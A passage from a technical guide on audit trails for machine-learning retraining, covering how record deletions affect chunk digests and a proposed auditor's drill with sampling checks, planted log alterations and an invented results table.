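Deleting individual customers' records does less harm. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for erasure and each has 100 payments in an unencrypted snapshot. Losing 100,000 of 4 billion rows would hardly affect a retraining experiment, though nobody could repeat the original run exactly. But if the payments are scattered at random, they fall in about 18% of the 500,000 chunks, and those chunks will no longer match their original digests.

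An attacker could hide an alteration among so many changed chunks. For each deletion, the issuer should therefore check the chunk against its old digest, remove the rows, compute a new digest, and log both digests with the row numbers and the legal reason. A program separate from the one that handles the request should sign the entry. Investigators then have to trust that program for the integrity of the chunk's remaining rows, but they can tell a lawful deletion from an unexplained change.

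### A drill for the auditor

An auditor can measure how well a trail works. The provisions quoted above set no numerical pass marks, so every threshold here is a suggestion.

The first measure is the share of production models with a complete record. The auditor should get the list of models from the servers, because a model deployed by hand may be missing from the registry. For each model, she hashes the file, looks for the matching retraining record and checks every required field.

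The second measure is the share of digests that match when she computes them again. Hashing every snapshot would take too long, but she can check random chunks after confirming that the list of chunk digests matches the signed record. If someone changed 3,000 scattered labels after hashing, about 0.6% of the chunks would be wrong. With *n* random chunks, her chance of finding at least one of them is

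1 − (1 − 0.006)^*n*

which is about 84% for 300 chunks and 99% for 770. At 4 MB each, 770 chunks come to only about 3 GB. She should count chunks with a logged deletion separately and check them against their new digests.

For the third measure, she tests whether the staff or their software notice an altered entry. She must not damage real evidence, so the issuer sets up a small test pipeline that writes to the same log and metadata store as the real one. She gives a sealed description of the planned alterations to someone outside the company. Then an administrator makes five changes to the test pipeline's entries:

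1. He changes the initiator in one record.
2. He deletes a record.
3. He inserts a record for a run that never took place.
4. He changes an old record and recalculates all the later digests in the chain.
5. He deletes the link between a run and its labels.

The fourth change tests whether anyone compares the log with the copies outside the company. She should also leave some test entries unchanged to see whether the checks raise false alarms. Separately, she can change one chunk of the test snapshot and confirm that training stops, as the NSA recommends.

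The last measure is the time needed to name the snapshot, initiator and approver of a model picked at random. Someone who did not build the trail should do the search, starting only from a file on a server. For model 397, the snapshot is txn-2026-09-14, the initiator is version 12 of the nightly schedule, which employee 20417 last edited, and the approver is version 3 of the recall rule, for which employee 11862 is responsible. Naming "svc-retrain" as the initiator should count as a failure. The searcher must also open the snapshot, because a correct address is little use if a clean-up job has deleted the files.

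| Measure | Suggested threshold | Result (invented example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production models with a complete record | 100% if the model can seriously harm people, otherwise 95% | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Chunks that match their current digest | 100% | 770 of 770, including 18 with logged deletions |
| Planted alterations detected | All five within 24 hours, with no false alarms | Four of five |
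| Time to name snapshot, initiator and approver | 30 minutes for each of five models | 6 to 19 minutes for four, no answer for the fifth |

The auditor should look at each failure separately, because a good average can hide a model that nobody can trace. In the invented drill, the fifth model was one of two without a complete record, because an engineer had copied it to a server by hand during an emergency and never finished the paperwork. The nightly check did not detect the missing link between a run and its labels, because it compared the records with the log but did not rebuild the links. After fixing both problems, the issuer should repeat the drill with different models and alterations, so that the staff can't prepare only for those they have already seen.
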